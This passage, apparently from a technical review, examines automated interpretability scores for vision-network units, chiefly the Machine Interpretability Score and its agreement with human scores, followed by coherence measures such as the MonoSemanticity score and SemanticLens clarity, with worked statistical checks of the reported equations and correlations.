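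The query images are therefore slightly less extreme than the explanation images, but all of them still come from the top or bottom 0.02% of the about one million photographs in the training set. A standard MIS gives little information about how a unit responds to the photographs in between. In the 2023 human study, Zimmermann and colleagues found that units people understood well with extreme query images were not necessarily easy to understand with milder ones. The MIS can also use milder queries, and the 2024 paper includes a version with queries from the 2nd and 98th percentiles of the activation range.

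The researchers tested the choice of 20 tasks on GoogLeNet in two ways. First, they built the usual 20 tasks but averaged over only the first n, for each n from 1 to 19. Then they rebuilt all the tasks for each n, as if they had chosen that number from the start. In both tests, the average difference from the 20-task score shrank as n grew, but it shrank more slowly when they rebuilt the tasks.

Rebuilding matters because the number of tasks also determines which images become queries. With five tasks, the program takes 50 images from each end and uses those ranked 46th to 50th as queries. With 20 tasks, it uses those ranked 181st to 200th. More tasks give a steadier average but slightly harder questions.

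This test is limited evidence that 20 tasks are enough, because the difference from the 20-task score must reach zero at 20 tasks for every unit. The curves show how much accuracy a researcher loses by using fewer tasks. Testing whether 20 is enough would require a comparison with a larger number, such as 40 or 100.

### One task, and a problem with α

Suppose the program has calculated these mean similarities for one task:

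| Query image | Similarity to positive images | Similarity to negative images | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly activating | 0.62 | 0.30 | Δ₊ = 0.32 |
| Weakly activating | 0.28 | 0.40 | Δ₋ = −0.12 |

The margin is 0.32 − (−0.12) = 0.44. The strong query looks more like the positive images and the weak one more like the negative images, so this is a clear success.

Zimmermann and colleagues report α = 0.16. Their equation multiplies the margin by α, which gives 0.44 × 0.16 ≈ 0.07. The sigmoid of 0.07 is about 0.52, so a clear success is barely better than a guess. Dividing by 0.16 instead gives 2.75 and a probability of about 0.94.

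Multiplying the margin by 0.16 cannot produce the scores in the paper. A cosine similarity lies between −1 and 1, so Δ₊ is at most 2, Δ₋ is at least −2, and the margin is at most 4. Multiplying 4 by 0.16 gives 0.64, and the sigmoid of 0.64 is about 0.65, so no task could have a higher probability. The MIS is an average of these probabilities, so no unit could have a higher score either. But the researchers report an average of 0.99 for the 42 highest-scoring new units in each of two networks, and averages of about 0.80 to 0.91 for whole models.

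With division, a task reaches 0.99 at a margin of about 0.74, and 0.80 at about 0.22. Both margins are plausible for real photographs. Machine learning researchers often divide by a constant like this before a sigmoid and call it a temperature, so the printed equation may have α on the wrong side. The value 0.16 could also be a misprint, or the program could rescale the similarities in a step that the paper leaves out.

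The mismatch also appears in the first preprint and the workshop version, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024), which give the same equation and value. The code would settle the question. The final paper places it in the supplementary material and refers readers to the project's website, but the program is described there only as using a "simple (hard-coded) binary classifier", with no mention of α. Division is therefore inferred from the published scores and has not been confirmed from the code.

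Anyone who implements the printed equation will get scores squeezed into a narrow band around 0.5. They may also get a different ranking of units, as in this example with two tasks per unit:

| | Margin, task 1 | Margin, task 2 | Tasks solved | Score if α multiplies | Score if α divides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A | 0.30 | 0.30 | 2 of 2 | 0.512 | 0.867 |
| Unit B | 0.90 | −0.20 | 1 of 2 | 0.514 | 0.610 |

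Multiplying by a small number keeps every value in the nearly linear part of the sigmoid. The score then depends almost entirely on the average margin, and unit B's one large success outweighs its failure. Dividing by that number instead moves large margins into the flat part of the curve, where extra similarity adds little, so a very clear success can't make up for a failure. Unit A then scores much higher, which is closer to the result the human test would give, since participants get no extra credit for an easy trial.

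Division also deals with the ceiling that Klindt's group found. A unit that passes every task by a margin of 0.1 scores about 0.65, and one that passes every task by 0.7 scores about 0.99. A simple count of correct choices would give both 100%.

### Calibrating the score with human answers

It isn't obvious how many people would notice a margin of 0.1 in similarity. The researchers therefore adjusted α on a random 5% of the units in IMI, the dataset of human answers, until the scores covered approximately the same range as the human ones.

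Five percent of IMI's 767 units is about 38 units, or around 1,150 human answers at about 30 per unit. These would have cost roughly 600 dollars at the dataset's average price per unit. Scoring a new unit takes no further human work, but "without humans" in the paper's title applies only to this last stage. DreamSim also learned from human judgements.

Zimmermann and colleagues argue convincingly that a method with one adjustable number is very unlikely to overfit, meaning to match the units used for fitting but fail on others. That number, α, stretches or compresses the whole scale and cannot raise the score of one particular unit, so 38 units are probably enough to set it. The researchers also compared the method with people on units not used for fitting, which is better evidence.

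The fitted α does not automatically carry over to other settings. A similarity function that spreads its values more widely than DreamSim would produce larger margins and need a different α. The researchers also suggest tuning the similarity function itself on answers from the two-choice test. This could bring the score closer to human judgement, but it would require far more human data than fitting α and bring back the risk of overfitting.

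### The score depends on the explanation

The MIS depends on both the unit and the type of explanation. All the examples so far use photographs, which helped people most in the human experiments. To score a unit with feature visualisations, the program puts synthetic images in the positive and negative sets and calculates the same differences. If generating these images involves randomness, the researchers recommend averaging over several sets.

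Zimmermann and colleagues tried this without refitting α, although they warn that other explanations may need other settings. Most of the averages per model were between about 0.55 and 0.7, well below those for photographs. Human scores also fall. The calculation may still work partly because any general gap between synthetic images and photographs affects both queries equally and cancels out. If every photograph looks 0.3 less similar to the positive visualisations than it would to positive photographs, Δ₊ and Δ₋ both fall by 0.3 and the margin stays the same.

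In the 2023 human study, units' scores with photographs were only partly correlated with their scores with visualisations, so people could understand some units better from one kind of explanation than from the other. The workshop version of the MIS paper proposes a general score for a unit, equal to its highest MIS over several types of explanation. This makes sense if the aim is to know whether any available explanation would help a person. The final paper suggests only that researchers could combine the scores in some way, and all its main results use photographs.

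### Which units get a score

The method works for any unit whose activation can rank images. Zimmermann and colleagues excluded nearly constant units, defined as those whose highest and lowest activations over the whole training set differ by less than 10⁻⁸. Ranking images by such a unit would be close to arbitrary. Of the 835 models they studied, 256 had no nearly constant units, while 22 had more than 5%.

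They also skipped each model's first and last layers, as the human study had. Skipping the last layer removes a useful check. Each unit in a classifier's last layer stands for a known category, such as "goldfinch", so its strongest images should mostly show that category and the two-choice test should be easy.

Von Rad and Seuffert (2024), in *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability*, scored the last layer in versions of GoogLeNet with some weights removed. They expected high scores but found consistently low ones. In three of these networks, all correlations between the category units' scores and the network's accuracy on those categories were below 0.09.

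Von Rad and Seuffert do not explain the low scores. One possible cause is DreamSim's sensitivity to differences within a category. It may give a low similarity to two goldfinches in different poses and settings, even though a person would immediately recognise both. Another possible cause is how they ran the calculation, since their paper describes the MIS in words and does not state how they applied α. It is unclear whether the result is a fault in the score until someone tests these units with human participants.

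Their study also shows that the MIS has little to do with a network's performance. Some pruned networks still had high scores when their accuracy was about 0.1%, which is what random guessing would achieve on ImageNet's 1,000 categories. This is consistent with the definition, because neither the calculation nor the human test involves the network's output. Von Rad and Seuffert point out that a network whose units mainly distinguish colours could classify almost at random, even though a person could easily predict which images would activate each unit.

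### What the calculation costs

Most of the computing time goes into finding the images that activate each unit most and least. The program does this by running the whole dataset through the model once and recording every unit's activations. When the explanation images are photographs, the same pass supplies both the explanations and the queries. Feature visualisations take much more computing time because making them requires hundreds of forward and backward passes.

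The similarities would require the next most computation. Each unit needs 36 similarities for each of 20 tasks, or 720 in total, so 70 million units need about 50 billion. Running DreamSim on a pair of images each time would be too slow. But a photograph's embedding does not depend on the image it is compared with, so the researchers computed each embedding once and stored it. Each similarity then took only two lookups and a cosine, and the same stored embeddings were used for every unit in every model.

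This shortcut suits LPIPS less well, because the program would have to store all the feature maps for each photograph instead of one short vector.

Scoring all the units in a model took less than an hour on average on a single graphics processor, such as an RTX 2080 Ti, a consumer card from 2018. The researchers estimate that reproducing all the paper's experiments would take about 1,000 hours of processor time.

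## How well the calculated score predicts human scores

A calculated score can replace human participants only if it predicts how well they would do on the same units. Researchers have checked this by comparing calculated and human results for single choices, units and whole models. They used either the answers in IMI, the human dataset from 2023, or new answers collected in the same way.

### Agreement on single choices

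Klindt and colleagues made the first comparison in 2023 by testing whether their closest-match program picked the same images as people for a ResNet-50. They tried LPIPS with five different AlexNet layers.

They reported the results as an area under the curve (AUC), which is calculated from how strongly the program favours one image over the other. Here that strength is presumably the gap between the two queries' similarities. Suppose we draw one random trial in which the participant picked the upper image and another in which the participant picked the lower one. The AUC is the probability that the program favours the upper image more strongly in the first trial than in the second. Guessing gives 0.5, and a program that always gets this comparison right gives 1.

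The highest AUC was 0.71, for units in the early part of the ResNet, 10 and 23 layers in. Agreement was weaker in the later layers.

Participants make mistakes, so an AUC of 1 was not a realistic target. If people are right 80% of the time, a program that always picks the correct image, with the same confidence each time, has an AUC of 0.8. Some agreement is also inevitable when people and the program are both usually right. If each is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, they agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of trials, and the AUC is also 0.68. The result of 0.71 is therefore weak evidence that the trials that are hard for people are also hard for the program.

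The score may drop in later layers because LPIPS compares images position by position, while later units often respond to whole objects, which can appear anywhere in a photograph. It may also drop because the closest-match rule ignores the negative images. The experiment changed neither the type of similarity function nor the rule, so it can't separate the two explanations.

### Scores for single units

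Zimmermann and colleagues calculated the Machine Interpretability Score (MIS) of every unit in IMI and compared it with the unit's human interpretability score (HIS), instead of comparing choices.

The calculated score and the human scores had a Pearson's correlation and a Spearman's correlation of 0.80. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the points on a graph of the two scores follow a straight line. Its square, here 64%, is the share of the variation in human scores that a straight-line prediction accounts for. Spearman's correlation is calculated the same way but uses ranks instead of scores, so it depends only on the order of the units. The calculated score predicts human scores far better than the contrast and sparseness measures from the 2023 study, which had almost no relation to them.

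The 0.80 correlation combines units from nine models, and for two of them IMI also includes repeats of the test with harder query images. The paper states only that the comparison covers every unit in IMI. If that includes the harder repeats, part of the correlation comes from the MIS falling when the task gets harder, which is easier to predict than differences between units on the same task. Separate correlations for each model and difficulty level would show how much this contributes.

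### Scores for whole models

The agreement looks much closer when the researchers average the scores for each model. Over 14 model conditions, Pearson's correlation was 0.98 and Spearman's 0.94. Zimmermann and colleagues call this strong evidence for the score, because they created it without using any information about the ranking of models.

The 14 conditions are nine models plus five repeats, presumably the ones with harder queries. The nine models had almost the same human scores in the standard test, around 80%. In the 2023 study, Zimmermann and colleagues found that accuracy fell sharply when they took query images from the 99th percentile of a unit's activations instead of the very top. The repeats therefore probably account for most of the range in the comparison, which runs from about 0.6 to 0.9.

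A wide gap between two groups can produce a high Pearson correlation by itself. Suppose the nine standard conditions average 0.80 on both scores and the five harder ones average 0.66. Within each group, the two scores are uncorrelated and each has a standard deviation of 0.02. Pearson's correlation over all 14 conditions would still be about 0.92.

Spearman's correlation is more informative here. In the same example it would be only about 0.69, well below the reported 0.94. If the five harder conditions are the lowest five on both scores, the 0.94 leaves room for so few ranking errors that the correlation among the nine models must be at least 0.77. The MIS therefore probably ranks the models much as people do, but the 0.98 makes the match look closer than it is.

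### Why averages hide errors

Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the comparison with LPIPS and DISTS in place of DreamSim. The table gives Pearson correlations with human scores. For the last column, they sorted the units by MIS into 20 equal-sized groups and compared each group's averages.

| Similarity function | Whole models | Single units | Groups of units |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | 0.98 | about 0.50 | 0.95 |
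| DISTS | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.98 |
| DreamSim | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.99 |

LPIPS, DISTS and DreamSim predict human scores for whole models about equally well, with DISTS very slightly ahead. They differ more on single units, where LPIPS accounts for about a quarter of the variation in human scores, DISTS for about half and DreamSim for nearly two-thirds.

An extreme example shows how both results can be true. Imagine two models with three units each:

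| Unit | Human score | Calculated score |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, unit 1 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Model A, unit 2 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Model A, unit 3 | 0.65 | 0.95 |
| **Model A, average** | **0.80** | **0.80** |
| Model B, unit 1 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Model B, unit 2 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Model B, unit 3 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| **Model B, average** | **0.60** | **0.60** |

Within each model, the calculated score ranks the units in the reverse order of their human scores, and the correlation between the two scores over all six units is −0.2. But the errors cancel within each model, so each model's average calculated score equals its average human score.

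Real errors are less regular, but they also shrink when researchers average over many units. If a function misjudges each unit by about 0.12 in a random direction, its average over 84 units (the number tested per model in 2023) is off by about 0.12/√84, or 0.013. An error that small hardly matters when scores range from 0.6 to 0.9 across conditions.

Averaging does not remove errors in the same direction. If LPIPS underrated every unit that responds to objects, a model with many such units would get too low an average. The high correlations across models are therefore evidence that none of the three functions has a large bias of this kind in the models tested, but not that a researcher can trust any particular unit's score.

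The grouped comparison has the same weakness. *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, the workshop version of the paper, gives noise in the human scores as the reason for grouping units. Grouping does reduce that noise, but it also averages out the function's mistakes, which is how LPIPS can rise from about 0.50 to 0.95. A grouped graph is still useful for checking whether units with an MIS of, say, 0.8 also have a human score of 0.8 on average.

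The three functions rank in the same order on single units as on the NIGHTS triplets. This suggests that a function that matches human similarity judgments more closely also gives better scores for units, although three functions are too few to establish a rule.

It is also unclear whether DreamSim's advantage comes from its tuning on human choices or from its three encoders, which were trained on far more data than the networks behind the other two functions. Even before tuning, these encoders matched human choices on NIGHTS more often than LPIPS or DISTS did. Running the MIS with the untuned encoders would show how much the tuning contributes, but Zimmermann and colleagues compared only the three functions in the table.

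### The noise ceiling

Each human score in IMI comes from only about 30 answers, so the scores are noisy and even a perfect metric could not reach a correlation of 1 with them. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that the highest correlation any metric could reach, called the noise ceiling, is 0.82. If this is right, DreamSim's 0.80 is almost as good as the data allow, and they conclude that showing an improvement over DreamSim might require more human answers.

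If a unit's true rate is 80%, its score measured from 30 answers has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/30), or about 0.073. Even a metric that predicted the true rate exactly would typically differ from the measured score by about that much.

The effect on the correlation depends on how much units really differ. If σ*true* is the standard deviation of the true rates across units and σ*noise* is the typical standard error, the ceiling is

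$$r_{\max}=\frac{\sigma_{\text{true}}}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{true}}^2+\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}}$$

The table gives the ceiling for three values of σ*true*, with a standard error of 0.073 for 30 answers and half that for 120.

| Standard deviation of true rates | Ceiling with 30 answers | Ceiling with 120 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

A ceiling of 0.82 would therefore mean that the true rates have a standard deviation of about 0.10. If they vary more, the ceiling is higher and DreamSim has more room for improvement.

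Nobody can observe the true rates directly, so Zimmermann and colleagues used a simulation. They treated each unit's measured human score as its true rate, drew simulated answers at that rate, and calculated the correlation between the MIS and the simulated scores. They repeated this 1,000 times.

This procedure, as described, should not produce 0.82. The measured scores already contain noise from the real participants, and the simulation adds more. Extra noise lowers a correlation on average, and the MIS correlates at only 0.80 with the original scores, so the simulated correlations should average less than 0.80. If the measured scores have a standard deviation of 0.15, for example, the result would be about 0.72. The result would also not be a ceiling for other metrics, because it depends on how well the MIS predicts human scores.

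The researchers may have run a different calculation from the one they describe. For example, they may have used the measured scores in place of a perfect metric and compared them with the simulated ones. This would overestimate the ceiling, because noise makes the measured scores more spread out than the true rates. But if this method gave 0.82, the true ceiling would be about 0.72, which is below the 0.80 that the MIS has already reached.

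The 0.82 may instead come from comparing two sets of simulated scores with each other, which would imply a true ceiling of about 0.88. This explanation is at least consistent with the MIS result, but it is a guess. The paper also gives the ceiling as 0.82 in the text but 0.80 in a figure caption.

Separately, the simulation makes the estimate too high by treating a unit's 30 answers as independent. In IMI, three people judged each set of images, so a unit's score depends on about ten sets, some easier than others. If the true rates for a unit's sets vary around 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.15, the standard error rises from 0.073 to about 0.083, which lowers the ceiling.

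The ceiling could therefore be too high or too low, which affects how good the MIS looks. Dividing the measured correlation by the ceiling estimates the MIS's correlation with the true rates. A ceiling of 0.82 gives an estimate of 0.98, which leaves about 5% of the variation in true rates unexplained. A ceiling of 0.88 gives an estimate of 0.91, which leaves about 17% unexplained, so a better similarity function could still make a noticeable difference.

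IMI contains the individual answers, which allow a more direct estimate:

1. Divide the image sets for each unit into two halves, so that each half has about 15 answers.
2. Calculate a human score from each half, and find the correlation *r* between the two scores across all units.
3. Calculate 2*r*/(1 + *r*), which estimates how consistent the scores from all 30 answers are.
4. Take the square root, which is the ceiling.

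For example, if the halves had a correlation of 0.6, the third step would give 0.75 and the ceiling would be about 0.87. Dividing the answers by image set rather than at random ensures that differences between sets count as noise.

The other way to learn more is to reduce the noise. *Beyond Top Activations*, which also describes crowdsourced tests of interpretability as noisy and costly, proposes a statistical method for combining ratings from several people. In its experiments, the method needed about a third as many ratings per image to overcome the noise. If the same gain applied to the two-choice test, 30 answers would be as informative as about 90 are now, and the standard error would fall from 0.073 to about 0.042. The gain might not carry over, because the paper's ratings are for a different task.

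### Predicting scores for untested units

All the comparisons above use human answers that already existed when the researchers designed the score. For a stricter test, Zimmermann and colleagues calculated the MIS first and collected the answers afterwards. They did this for GoogLeNet and a ResNet-50:

1. They calculated the MIS of every unit that IMI did not already cover.
2. In each network, they chose the 42 units with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest. In GoogLeNet, each group is about 0.6% of the units.
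3. They recruited 236 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who took the same two-choice test as in the 2023 study.
4. They compared the results with the human scores of the randomly chosen units in IMI.

The highest-scoring units had an average MIS of 0.99 in both networks. The lowest-scoring ones averaged 0.63 in GoogLeNet and 0.59 in the ResNet-50, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. In both networks, people did best on the units with the highest MIS, worse on the random units and worst on those with the lowest MIS, and the differences were statistically significant. The human averages were also close to the predicted ones.

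This is the best evidence for the MIS, because the researchers could not have adjusted the score to fit answers that they did not yet have. It also shows that the score is useful in practice for picking out a network's clearest units, or the ones that people can barely understand, from thousands of candidates.

The researchers call the experiment causal and interventional, which overstates what they did. They chose which units to test, but they did not change a unit to see whether people then found it easier or harder to interpret. The calculated score successfully predicted the human scores, but the experiment does not explain why the two agree.

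For the new units, Pearson's correlation was 0.85 and Spearman's was 0.81. Both are slightly higher than the 0.80 for IMI, but this doesn't show that the predictions were more accurate, because choosing units from the two ends of the range raises a correlation even when the typical error stays the same.

To see this, suppose that the MIS always misses the human score by about 0.09. Among random units whose MIS has a standard deviation of 0.12, Pearson's correlation would be

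$$\frac{0.12}{\sqrt{0.12^2+0.09^2}}=0.80$$

Now suppose we keep only two groups, one with an MIS of 0.99 and the other with 0.61. The standard deviation of the MIS becomes 0.19, and the correlation becomes

$$\frac{0.19}{\sqrt{0.19^2+0.09^2}}\approx 0.90$$

The errors are the same size in both cases, but they are smaller relative to the differences between units. The reported 0.85 is lower than the 0.90 in this example. That could happen if the human scores of the two groups were closer together than the MIS predicted, or if the errors were larger for these units.

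The experiment is a weak test of how well the MIS ranks units within each group. If every unit in the top group had a higher human score than every unit in the bottom group, but the order within each group were random, Spearman's correlation would be 0.75, only a little below the reported 0.81. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the MIS can separate very easy units from very hard ones. For the large majority of units in between, the best available figure is still the 0.80 from IMI.

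### Feature visualisations

Zimmermann and colleagues also checked the MIS for units that people had judged from feature visualisations. Across models, its Pearson correlation with human scores was 0.95 and its Spearman correlation was 0.88.

The method works for a second type of explanation without refitting α, which is encouraging. But this comparison has fewer conditions, because the 2023 study made no visualisations for vision transformers. The paper also gives no correlation across single units for visualisations. With photographs, LPIPS's correlation with human scores was 0.98 across models but only about 0.50 across units, so the 0.95 across models for visualisations gives little indication of how well the MIS would predict human scores for single units.

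### Replication and reuse

A small group of researchers produced all these comparisons. Zimmermann and Brendel worked on both IMI and the MIS, and Klindt worked on both the 2023 comparison and the MIS. As of October 2026, no independent team appears to have published a replication, although a small one could easily have gone unnoticed.

Klindt also co-wrote *Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026), the clearest recent reuse of the score. It studies the mathematical conditions under which each unit in a network comes to represent a single underlying variable, and uses the MIS as one of its measures. This shows that researchers have begun to treat the score as a standard tool, but it adds no evidence about the score's accuracy.

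Other teams have collected new human judgements with different tasks. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* covers six recent vision models, and *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) compares its own calculated measures with human judgements. Neither uses the two-choice test for these judgements, so their results can't confirm or contradict the 0.80.

A useful replication would be inexpensive. Because IMI is public, an independent team could recalculate the correlations for each model and estimate the noise ceiling without recruiting participants. Testing the units in the middle of the range would require new answers from people. Testing 168 new units, as many as in the 2024 experiment, would cost about $2,700 at IMI's average of about $16 per unit.

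## Scoring a unit by how alike its strongest images are

Coherence scores are simpler than the MIS because they don't use the two-choice test or negative images. They measure the similarity among the images that activate a unit most strongly. A unit whose strongest images all show feathers scores higher than one whose strongest images mix cat faces with car fronts.

Leaving out the negative images solves one problem with the MIS. The unit whose weakest images all show open water would get a low coherence score if its strongest images had nothing in common, because the calculation doesn't include the photographs of water.

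The change also removes a safeguard, because a coherence score omits the MIS's subtractions. If a similarity function gives fairly high values to any two photographs, every unit gets a fairly high score, including units with no pattern.

### The Interpretability Index

Klindt and colleagues proposed the Interpretability Index in 2023, alongside their closest-match program. It is the average similarity between all pairs of a unit's five strongest images. Five images make ten pairs, so with *M* = 5 the index is

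$$\text{II}=\frac{2}{M(M-1)}\sum_{j<k}\text{sim}(x_j,x_k)$$

The group used the same three similarity functions as in their simulated test. With category labels, for example, a pair of images counts as 1 if the labels match and 0 otherwise. If the five images are three cats and two cars, four of the ten pairs match (three cat pairs and one car pair), so the index is 0.4, compared with 1.0 for a unit whose images are all cats.

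The paper describes the index as an average, but its printed formula is slightly different. The formula sums over all 25 ordered pairs, including each image with itself, and divides by 5. With this formula, the cats and cars would score 2.6 and a pure cat unit would score 5. The ranking of the units doesn't change, because every unit has the same number of images.

The values have no natural scale either way. LPIPS is a distance, so the group's LPIPS scores are negative, with reported averages of around −0.02. The paper notes that the units of measurement are arbitrary. An index of −0.016 is better than one of −0.019 from the same function, but neither number indicates whether a person would understand the unit.

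The index takes so little compute that it can be used for searches that would be impractical with human participants. For each pair of neurons in a layer, Klindt's group added the two activations together and checked whether the combined unit scored higher than either neuron alone. A layer of 256 neurons has 32,640 pairs.

The index's main weakness is that it uses few images. If a unit responds to cats and cars but slightly more strongly to cats, all five images may show cats, and the index will be as high as for a pure cat unit. Using more images helps with this unit but can lower the score of a specialised one. If only 20 photographs in the dataset contain what a unit responds to, the top 100 will include 80 unrelated ones.

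### The MonoSemanticity score

Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, avoid choosing a number of images. Units differ in how specialised they are, so the researchers use every image in a large set and give more weight to those that activate the unit more strongly. They call the result the MonoSemanticity score (MS), and calculate it as follows:

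1. Run all *N* images through an encoder and take the cosine similarity *s* of every pair of embeddings. The main results use DINOv2, and further tests use CLIP.
2. Record the activation *a* of the unit for each image.
3. Rescale the activations so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1.
4. Give each pair of images a weight *r*, equal to the product of their two rescaled activations.
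5. Average the similarities of all the pairs, using these weights.

In symbols, the third and fourth steps are

$$\tilde a_n=\frac{a_n-a_{\min}}{a_{\max}-a_{\min}}\qquad r_{nm}=\tilde a_n\,\tilde a_m$$

A pair gets a large weight only if both images activate the unit strongly. If either image has a rescaled activation of zero, the pair has no effect.

Suppose three images have rescaled activations of 1, 0.9 and 0.1. (In a real set the lowest value would be exactly 0, but a small positive number makes the arithmetic easier to follow.) The first two images look alike and the third is different from both:

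| Pair | Weight | Similarity | Weight × similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images 1 and 2 | 1 × 0.9 = 0.90 | 0.8 | 0.720 |
| Images 1 and 3 | 1 × 0.1 = 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.010 |
| Images 2 and 3 | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.009 |
| **Total** | **1.09** | | **0.739** |

An earlier preprint of the paper divides the total by the number of pairs, which gives 0.739/3 ≈ 0.25. The published version divides by the sum of the weights, which gives 0.739/1.09 ≈ 0.68:

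$$\text{MS}=\frac{\sum_{n<m} r_{nm}\,s_{nm}}{\sum_{n<m} r_{nm}}$$

Only the published formula fits the reported scores, in which the best SAE units have an MS of 1.00. With the preprint's formula, a score of 1 would require every pair of images to have a weight of 1, so every image would have to activate the unit as strongly as possible. That can't happen, because the rescaling always sets at least one image's activation to 0.

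For a specialised unit, the preprint's formula would give a score close to zero. The 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set make 1.25 billion pairs. A unit that responds to only 50 images has 1,225 pairs with any weight, so its score could not exceed about one in a million even if those images were identical. The preprint and the published paper also report the same table of highest scores for CLIP, which suggests that the researchers corrected only the written equation and that their calculation was already right.

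### Units that respond to almost everything

Dividing by the sum of the weights brings the MS close to the plain average similarity for units that are active on most images. In the example above, the plain average of the three similarities is 0.33. Raising the third activation from 0.1 to 0.9 changes the weights to 0.90, 0.90 and 0.81. The MS then falls from 0.68 to 0.34, even though the images are the same, because the weights are nearly equal.

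The general relation, with bars for plain averages over all pairs, is

$$\text{MS}=\bar s+\frac{\text{Cov}(r,s)}{\bar r}$$

The covariance is positive when pairs with larger weights tend to be more similar. It is zero when the weights are all the same or vary independently of similarity, and the MS then equals the average similarity of the whole dataset.

This probably applies to the ordinary neurons of a vision model. According to the preprint, an image produces non-zero values in all 1,024 neurons of a CLIP layer on average, compared with about 20 units in an SAE trained on that layer. Many neurons also take negative values. If a neuron's activations run from −4 to 4 and most images are near 0, rescaling turns −4 into 0 and 0 into 0.5, so a pair of photographs that barely affect the neuron still gets a weight of 0.25.

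These pairs vastly outnumber the pairs that activate the neuron strongly. With 50,000 images, the 1.25 billion ordinary pairs have a combined weight of about 310 million. The 50 strongest images form 1,225 pairs, each with a weight of at most 1, so together they contribute at most about 0.0004% of the total weight. Even if those 50 images were identical, the MS would hardly change.

SAE units don't have this problem because their activation is exactly zero for most images. Rescaling then only divides by the maximum, which cancels out in the MS formula.

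If this explanation is right, ordinary neurons should all score about the same, whichever model they come from, and the score should change with the encoder that compares the images. The results that the preprint reports fit both predictions:

| Neurons from | Encoder that compares the images | Average MS in each layer | Standard deviation within a layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L | DINOv2 | 0.0135 | 0.0002 to 0.0004 |
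| CLIP ViT-L | CLIP ViT-B | 0.481 to 0.484 | 0.004 to 0.008 |
| SigLIP | CLIP ViT-B | 0.481 | 0.001 to 0.005 |

Like CLIP, SigLIP matches images with text. The two models' neurons have nearly the same average score when the same encoder compares the images, but changing the encoder moves the average for CLIP's neurons from 0.0135 to 0.48. Pach and colleagues add two more vision models in the published version. In each of the four models, the highest-scoring original neuron in the last layer has an MS of 0.01 when DINOv2 compares the images.

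Pach's group interprets the low scores as evidence that the neurons respond to a wide range of objects, such as mobile phones and rulers. They may be right, but a neuron whose strongest images are clearly alike would probably get the same score if it also had moderate activations for all other images. For CLIP's neurons, this explanation is an inference from the formula and the pattern of results. A researcher could check it by calculating whether the unweighted average similarity of the same images is 0.0135 with DINOv2 and 0.48 with CLIP.

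*Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Benson, Yang and Reichstein, 2026) makes a similar comparison for satellite images. It trains SAEs on the outputs of two models that describe each patch of the Earth's surface as a vector. The paper reports that a unit firing equally on all of its images would have an MS of 0.262. The original dimensions of the two models averaged 0.265 and 0.263, and recombining them with either principal component analysis or independent component analysis gave 0.262. These units are as dense as CLIP's neurons, and their scores are almost exactly what the formula predicts.

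Indirect support also comes from *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (Filus and Pokuciński, 2026), which measured the average cosine similarity between image embeddings on Mini-ImageNet, a smaller collection of photographs. It was 0.52 for CLIP and 0.07 for DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. The CLIP value is close to the score of 0.48 for CLIP's neurons, although the two studies used different images.

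A difference in MS between an SAE unit and an ordinary neuron therefore reflects both how alike their strongest images are and how many other images affect the score. Scoring the unit and the neuron with the same number of top images, as the Interpretability Index does, would separate these effects.

### Reading an MS value

An MS means little without the average similarity of the dataset, which serves as its baseline. For one set of SAE units on CLIP's last layer, the average MS is 0.23 with DINOv2 embeddings and 0.62 with CLIP embeddings, where the baseline is 0.48. The two results are closer when measured as a share of the distance from the baseline to 1, at 0.22 and 0.27. Benson and colleagues recommend reporting MS with this baseline and with the score of an SAE whose dictionary is random.

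A unit can score below the baseline if it responds to a few unrelated photographs that are less alike than a random pair. The lowest SAE unit scores in Pach's tests are −0.14 with DINOv2 and 0.06 with CLIP.

Units that respond to very few images can also score extremely high. If only two images activate a unit, its MS is the similarity of those two, and if only one does, the score is undefined because all the weights are zero. The SAEs with a best score of 1.00 are mostly the widest ones, with 64 times as many units as the original layer. Different photographs of the same kind of object would rarely have a cosine similarity that high, so the units with that score may be responding to a few near-duplicate photographs. Benson and colleagues exclude features that are active on fewer than 20 image patches to avoid this problem.

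### Clarity and polysemanticity

A unit's strongest images can have a low average similarity because the unit responds to two clear concepts, such as cats and cars, or because the images are all only loosely related. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* has separate measures for these cases. SemanticLens is a method for searching, labelling and comparing a network's units using the images that activate them.

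For each unit, the researchers collect the images that activate it most strongly, 30 in their ImageNet experiments. They crop each image to the part that activates the unit. To find this part, they trace the activation back to the pixels and remove areas that contribute less than 1% of the highest contribution. For the feather unit, a good crop would keep the plumage and remove the sky and greenery, which other methods would include in the comparison. The tracing method did not yet work for vision transformers, so the researchers used a coarser map of the unit's activity for those models.

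A foundation model, which is a large pretrained network for general use, turns the crops into embeddings. The researchers used Mobile-CLIP and DINOv2 for photographs, and a specialised version of CLIP for skin lesions. The clarity of a unit is the average cosine similarity between all pairs of its *n* embeddings:

$$\text{clarity}=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\cos(v_i,v_j)$$

Clarity is meant to measure how easily a person could grasp the common theme of the images. The researchers expect it to be low when the images have a lot of distracting background, or when the concept is so abstract that the images seem unrelated at first glance.

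There is a faster way to calculate the same number. If we scale every embedding to length 1 and call their average *m*, then

$$\text{clarity}=\frac{n}{n-1}\left(\|m\|^2-\frac1n\right)$$

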